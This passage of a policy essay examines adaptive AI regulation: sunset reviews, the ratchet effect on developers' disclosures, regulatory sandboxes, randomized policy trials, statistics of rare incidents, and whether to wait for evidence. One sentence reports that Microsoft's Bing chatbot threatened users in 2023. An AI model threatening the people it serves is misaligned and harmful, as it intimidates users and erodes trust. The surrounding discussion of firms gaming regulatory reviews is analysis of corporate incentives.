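That history is relevant to proposals for a federal law that would override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 reportedly limited its override to three years. The shorter term would give states a date to prepare for, but by then developers would have organised their business around a single national rule and would lobby for an extension, much as internet providers did.

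Sunset reviews do sometimes lead to abolition. Since 1977, Texas has put most of its state agencies on an expiry schedule, usually of 12 years, and a commission reviews each agency before it expires. By the commission's count, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, out of several hundred reviews. Regulations would probably be abolished less often, because a rule that thousands of firms have built into their products is harder to replace than an agency.

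### Hiding progress from the reviewer

The central objection to adaptive regulation is that revising rules also relies on assumptions about how developers and markets will respond. Officials assume that the evidence they collect does not change when people expect them to act on it.

Economists call one form of this problem the ratchet effect, from Soviet factories whose managers learned not to exceed the plan by much because planners would raise the next target. Martin Weitzman calculated its size in 1980. Suppose a firm earns $100 for each point by which it beats its target, and the regulator then moves the next target halfway to what the firm achieved. An extra point today earns $100, but it also raises next year's target by half a point, the following year's by a quarter, and so on, which loses the firm $100 in later rewards. A firm that cares about the future as much as the present therefore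 gains nothing from the extra point.

Firms normally value later money less. If a firm discounts the future at a yearly rate r, and the regulator moves the target by a fraction λ of the gap, then

share of the incentive that remains = r ÷ (r + λ)

At a discount rate (r) of 10%, 17% of the incentive remains if the regulator moves the target by half of the gap (λ = 0.5), and 50% remains if it moves the target by a tenth. A developer in a close race may care far more about this year than later ones. If its discount rate is 50%, half of the incentive remains even when the target moves by half of the gap. The ratchet effect should therefore be weaker for frontier developers than it was for Soviet factories, as long as the race lasts.

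An AI developer that publishes a better safety method shows regulators what they could require from everyone, and one that reports a dangerous ability early gives them a reason to tighten the rules. A California bill introduced in early December 2026 could create a more severe version of this problem. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing that the largest developers may devote to recursive self-improvement. The limits would apply to the five fastest-moving companies, and a state office would adjust them every quarter.

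A developer ranked fifth would gain a lot by appearing to rank sixth. It could delay a release until after the ranking or classify some research under another heading. The bill's independently verified monthly reports would make this harder, but the verifiers would need to see unreleased models and agree on what counts as self-improvement work.

Nobody has shown that AI developers hide progress for this reason. The most relevant evidence so far suggests otherwise, since Anthropic disclosed its efficiency gains while asking for a lower threshold. But Anthropic is only one company, and it wants stricter rules. A developer that opposes regulation would be a better test, though outsiders would have trouble noticing what it withheld.

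Companies can also be expected to lobby. Every scheduled review reopens a settled argument, and a company with a permanent legal team can afford more rounds than a charity can. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups dislike planned adaptation for this reason. They also suspect that firms value stability most of all, preferring "a poorly conceived rule" to one that keeps changing. If that is right, many companies would oppose regular reviews even when a review might relax their duties, which may help explain why planned adaptation is so rare.

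### Formulas and steady rules

Fixing a formula in advance addresses much of this objection. If the rule changes with something the firm cannot influence, such as the size of the economy, λ is zero and the firm keeps the whole reward for improving. Lobbying cannot change how the formula applies once it is law, but companies can lobby over which formula to adopt or press legislators to suspend it.

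Regulators can also base each firm's target on the results of its competitors. Then a developer that improves makes the rule stricter for others, not for itself. This works best with many firms, because a group as small as five frontier developers could fairly easily reach an understanding that nobody will improve too fast.

A formula works only if the regulator keeps to it. In August 1994 Britain's electricity regulator set price limits for regional distribution companies for the five years from April 1995, so that they could keep any savings they made in that time. One of the companies, Northern Electric, then fought off a takeover by promising its shareholders about £5 a share, which revealed how generous the limits were. In March 1995, before the limits took effect, the regulator announced that he would reopen them, and he later cut them further. Customers benefited, but other companies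 learned that revealing their savings could lead to tighter limits.

Formulas also depend on forecasts. If a law lowers a threshold of 10^26 FLOP threefold every year to match gains in efficiency, but the true gain is tenfold, the threshold after two years is about 1.1 × 10^25, or 11 times the 10^24 needed to mark the same capability. A fixed threshold would be 100 times too high, so even a poor formula does much better than none. But a formula can't replace compute with a better measure, the way the EPA changed its measure of soot. That takes a review, preferably one done by people who do not write the rule and who can get some of their evidence independently of the firms, or one that tries the new rule on some firms first.

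Frequent revision costs money even when every revision is correct. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) argues that reviewers should count the cost of changing a rule as well as the benefit. Suppose a developer can meet a testing duty by building its own facility, which costs $6 million and lasts ten years, or by hiring contractors for $1.5 million a year. If the duty is permanent, the facility saves $9 million over the decade. If the duty expires after three years, contractors cost only $4.5 million, so the developer hires them. If legislators then renew the duty twice, the developer will have spent $13.5 million over nine years and still have no facility.

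Ignoring interest, the facility is worth building if the developer thinks each renewal has more than roughly a one in four chance. Routine renewals can therefore persuade firms to invest, but only because firms stop taking the expiry date seriously. A sunset clause that firms take seriously gives legislators a real chance to drop a bad rule, but it also discourages the long-term spending that a good rule needs to work.

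The burden of frequent rule changes depends on what compliance requires. A developer can rewrite a safety framework in weeks, so yearly changes to its required contents are a small burden. Secure data centres and chip factories take years to build and many more to recover their cost. Their owners need to know which rules will still apply when construction ends, so a government that revises those rules every few months will attract less of the investment it wants.

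## Policy experiments and regulatory sandboxes

Revising a rule for everyone every year is expensive, so governments sometimes try it first with a few firms, or in a few places or periods, and compare the results with what happens elsewhere. They use the comparison to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Sandboxes provide the weakest comparison, staggered introduction a better one, and random assignment the best.

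### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a small number of firms sell a new product to real customers for a limited time, under close supervision and with some of the usual rules relaxed. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, opened the first one to applicants in June 2016. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*).

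Each firm in the British sandbox has its own case officer. The FCA can give the firm a restricted licence, waive particular rules or promise in writing not to take enforcement action. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records 146 applicants in the first year. The regulator accepted 50 of them, and 41 went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment. These figures have no comparison group, and firms that impressed the regulator might have attracted investment without the sandbox.

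Two later studies tried to provide the comparison. One, by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, used the fact that firms entered the sandbox in groups at different times. It found that entry made a firm 50% more likely to raise money, increased the average amount by 15%, and improved its chances of survival. The FCA repeats the funding figures in its own *10 Year Anniversary* publicity.

Hellmann and colleagues paired each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same year and industry. In an average quarter, 17.4% of the sandbox firms raised money, against 12.8% of the others. But the sandbox firms had done at least as well before they entered (19.6%) as afterwards (16.2%). This suggests that the FCA picked promising firms rather than making them more successful. The funding comparison had only 38 pairs, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

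Neither funding nor survival shows whether a firm's customers were better off. An insurer that wrongly refuses claims may still please its investors and stay in business for years. One firm in the first year of the FCA's sandbox found that people who tried its savings product saved significantly more than similar customers without it. More firms could run such comparisons, but they would be testing products rather than rules. To learn whether a rule is worth keeping, a regulator has to compare firms that must obey it with similar firms that are exempt.

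### Starting in some places first

Regulators can compare places with and without a rule if it starts at different times in different places. Suppose complaints fall from 50 to 40 a month in a region with a new rule, and from 50 to 46 in a region where the rule hasn't started. Regulators would then attribute a fall of 6 to the rule, since a fall of 4 would probably have happened anyway.

The calculation assumes that the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the rule. That is doubtful when politicians choose which region goes first, since a state may pass a law because the problem is getting worse there. Matching on earlier trends, as the study of searches after age-check laws did, helps, but it can't account for whatever made legislators act when they did.

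### Drawing lots

If a lottery decides which firms a rule covers, the covered and uncovered firms differ at the outset only by chance. Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin (2011), in *Randomizing Law*, argue that governments should test far more of their laws this way, though they concede that it will not suit every policy. They propose that agencies, once they have some practice, should normally publish a "randomization impact statement" when they justify a policy. They also see a political advantage, which is that opponents can agree to a trial because each side expects the results to support its position.

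The Gujarat pollution audits discussed earlier are a rare example of a real regulation tested by random assignment. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) took all 473 factories required to hire a private auditor in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half to new rules. Under the old rules, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the pollution limit. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more honestly at the factories under the new rules.

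About six months after the last audit, the researchers had pollution measured at every factory. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, about a fifth of the normal spread between readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties. The trial therefore measured the outcome the rule was meant to improve, which none of the sandbox studies did. But it tested four changes together, so it can't show whether the lottery for auditors, the fixed fee, the surprise rechecks or the later bonus for accuracy mattered most. The state regulator took part from the start, which 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* lists among the reasons the findings influenced policy.

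A randomized pilot is not always worth the money. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, raised the smallest price step for some shares from one cent to five cents for two years. Supporters hoped that more analysts would then study those companies. Analyst coverage did not increase, and investors paid substantially more to trade. The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on Evidence-Based Regulation and the Limits of Pilot Studies* (2019) points out that the SEC could have learned the cost from existing data, because a five-cent step on a $50 share is much like a one-cent step on a $10 share. It adds that officials sometimes launch a pilot to delay a policy they dislike.

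### AI sandboxes in 2026

The EU's AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus gave them another year. A firm that follows the agreed sandbox plan in good faith is safe from fines under the act but is still liable for any damage it does to others. National authorities must publish yearly reports, or summaries of them, with lessons from the sandboxes and, where relevant, suggestions for revising the act.

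On paper, this is the best link between a sandbox and a rule in AI law, but the timing weakens it. A country that opens its sandbox in August 2027 must submit its first report in August 2028, eight months after most high-risk duties begin. The EU also has little experience to build on. Dardykina (2025) complains in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* that nobody has made a genuine effort to evaluate how well Europe's earlier financial sandboxes worked.

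Utah has gone furthest in testing AI with real customers. It was the first American state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, in a pilot run by Doctronic. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal law do not allow this, but that Utah officials waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not step in. By July the state's medical board wanted the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

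Utah expanded the programme instead. In October it approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). They range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and this time Utah brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The evaluators could resolve much of the dispute with the medical board if Utah let them randomly assign patients who ask for a renewal to either the chatbot or a doctor. Without that comparison, they can count the chatbot's mistakes but can't tell whether doctors would have made fewer.

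Britain's FCA now runs a "Supercharged Sandbox", which gives firms data and AI tools to develop products but no access to live customers. It drew 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17%, or about 22 firms. About 95 other firms applied to the original sandbox, which accepted 13%. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* reports such counts alongside success stories about individual firms. This information is useful to future applicants, but legislators could not use it to decide whether to change any rule.

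### What a quiet record can rule out

Sandboxes are small, and the harms that worry regulators most are rare. Suppose each firm has the same chance p of causing a serious incident, independently of the others. The chance that n firms all stay out of trouble is

(1 − p)^n

At the usual 95% level, the largest plausible p given a clean record makes this expression equal 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that p is about 3/n.

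If none of the 30 firms in a sandbox has a serious incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true incident rate is about 10% by the 3/n approximation, or 9.5% exactly. If one firm in eleven would cause a serious incident, a sandbox of 30 would still have none about 6% of the time. One incident among 30 firms is also weak evidence about the true rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%.

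Doctronic's pilot involved more cases. Under the terms announced in January 2026, physicians were to check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of medicine before the software worked alone. Even if they found no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 1.2%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 renewals without a dangerous error.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, use the space shuttle Challenger as a warning, since it flew nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986. After nine such flights, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk of disaster per flight is still 28%. Counting all 24 earlier shuttle flights lowers that limit only to about 12%.

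These limits are optimistic for AI because they assume independent trials. If 30 sandbox firms all build on the same general-purpose model, one flaw in the model can affect all of them, so 30 clean records may provide little more evidence than one.

### Three assumptions in every trial

Regulators run trials because they can't predict how firms will react, but a trial needs response assumptions of its own.

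**Sandboxes assume that firms will behave the same way after the test as during it.** Unlike patients and doctors in a blinded drug trial, firms always know which rule they are under, and the Roundtable notes that this lets them game the result. A company that wants a waiver made permanent will be on its best behaviour until the decision. The sandbox's safeguards also affect the results. The FCA required firms testing automated financial advice to have qualified advisers check it, and made many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies guarantee full refunds. Those customers were safe partly because of protections that may disappear after launch.

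A trial can also understate a rule's effect. If complying is expensive, firms may wait out a temporary rule that they believe will expire. The trial then shows no effect, though a permanent rule would have had one.

A trial that applies a rule to only some firms assumes that the treated and untreated firms don't affect each other. Economists call a breach of this assumption interference. Suppose two groups of chatbot companies are each responsible for 50 units of harm, and a lottery puts stricter safety rules on one group. Malicious users who account for 10 of its units then switch to the other group. Harm is now 40 under the rule and 60 outside it, so the rule appears to cut harm by a third, even though total harm is still 100. Once the rule covers every company, users can't switch to an unregulated one, and the rule's real effect could be larger or smaller than the trial suggested.

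Researchers have measured the effects of a policy experiment in American stock trading. A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. The "uptick rule" stopped short sellers from pushing a falling price down further. In 2005 the SEC lifted the rule for every third stock in an index of 3,000, and in July 2007 for all stocks. In *Potential pilot problems*, Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2019) measured how impatient short sellers were. An impatient short seller sells at once, giving up the small margin earned by waiting for a buyer.

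In 2007, the margin fell by 3.8 hundredths of a percent in the shares that lost the rule, and by 1.1 hundredths in the shares that had lost it two years earlier, for which nothing had officially changed. The usual method treats the second group as the control and subtracts its fall, which gives an effect of 2.7. But Boehmer and colleagues think the repeal caused both falls, because traders could now sell whole baskets containing both kinds of shares at once. If so, the full effect was 3.8 and the usual method understated it by 29%. In 2005, the method had overstated the effect, because short sellers moved from shares that were still under the rule to shares that weren't.

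Other things may also have changed in July 2007. When the researchers adjusted for market conditions, the fall in the control shares shrank to 0.8 but did not disappear. A lottery also does not prevent researchers' later choices from biasing their results. Many later papers used the SEC's lottery to explain other company behavior. *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment* re-examined four of them and found minimal support for their results.

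Hellmann and colleagues found interference in the British sandbox too. After a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry within two or three quarters, and more of them raised money after four. The researchers consider this the sandbox's main benefit, since outsiders can copy a business model once they see that the regulator accepts it. It also complicates their other result, because their control firms came from the same industries and some probably gained from the sandbox without entering it.

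Regulators who base wider rules on a sandbox assume that its results will hold at large scale, which may not be true. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority could give 41 firms a case officer each, but it could not do that for a whole industry. A few thousand patients may answer a prescription chatbot's questions honestly, but once millions use it, some will learn which answers get them the pills they want and post those answers online. The product can also change after the trial, because the company behind the underlying model may replace that model every few months.

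### Putting the four instruments on trial

The Gujarat experiment had 473 factories, but there are only about five frontier AI developers. A lottery that puts a rule on two of the five has only ten possible outcomes, so even if the rule had no effect, those two would have the best safety records one time in ten. Officials can't learn much from randomizing among frontier companies, but they could randomize smaller things, such as models, inspections or days of waiting.

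| Instrument | What officials could assign by lot | What would spoil or limit the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation mandate | which employers or app makers get an auditor chosen and paid from a central fund | clients switch to suppliers outside the trial |
| Licensing | whether a model's review lasts 10 or 30 days | rivals gain during the longer wait; catastrophes are too rare to show up |
| Compute threshold | which models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP carry the duties | developers wait for a temporary duty to end, or apply one standard to all their models |
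| Export control | which resellers and data centres get surprise inspections | chips pass from one buyer to another; Beijing reacts to the policy as a whole |

Evaluation mandates are the best candidates for policy experiments. New York City could copy the Gujarat design almost unchanged, because its hiring law covers many employers and officials could run the same bias test on software in the treatment and control groups. For licensing, a trial could measure how many more flaws partners find between day 10 and day 30. Nobody knows how much the 12 days that GPT-5.6 spent in limited release achieved.

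Export controls are the hardest to test. Officials can try out ways of enforcing them, but they can't test the central claim that the controls slow Chinese AI, because they can't observe how it would have developed without them. The 2007 rule from which officials dropped 18 product codes, which became a trial only through an accident of drafting, is about as close to one as chip policy is likely to get.

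### Whether to wait for evidence

If trials can answer only some of the questions, governments have to decide what to do about the rest in the meantime. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that when policy is "highly committal", the risks that motivate it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Governor Newsom gave a similar reason that year for vetoing California's first frontier AI bill, saying the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and regard estimates of the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence as meaningless, because there is no past data to calibrate them.

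There are practical reasons for this position beyond reluctance to regulate. A strict rule based on a guess can raise prices, drive out small firms and be very hard to repeal, as experience with drug approval and internet taxes suggests. It can also miss its target, as a compute threshold does when developers learn to get more capable models from smaller training runs.

Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is not neutral, because the companies that might face regulation produce much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and they have no data on unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades asking for more research. They add that five of the opposing article's 17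 authors had ties to AI companies that it did not list.

The tobacco comparison is the weakest part of this. Some people do ask for evidence in bad faith, but that doesn't show that less evidence is enough. Undisclosed interests are a reason to check an argument, but they don't refute it. The point about who holds the evidence is much stronger, because waiting for more evidence doesn't help if nobody has to reveal it.

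Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that substantive rules need a good deal of evidence. Process rules, such as duties to document tests and report incidents, produce evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them early. Bommasani and colleagues, from the other camp, also wanted incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, but did not say what regulators should do to bring them about.

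The case for running trials before setting strict rules is stronger for common harms than for rare disasters. Bias in hiring software affects thousands of people a year, so a year or two of trials would teach regulators a lot before they set a strict limit. But if each AI model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, a few dozen models would probably cause none, and regulators would see the same result if there were no danger. If they waited for data before acting, they would have to wait until a disaster happened.

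Near misses can give regulators some of the evidence they are waiting for, because they are more common than disasters. Newsom made his November 2026 proposals in response to such incidents. Supporters of waiting can say that the evidence came and he acted on it. Critics can answer that it came from accidents that happened to be mild.
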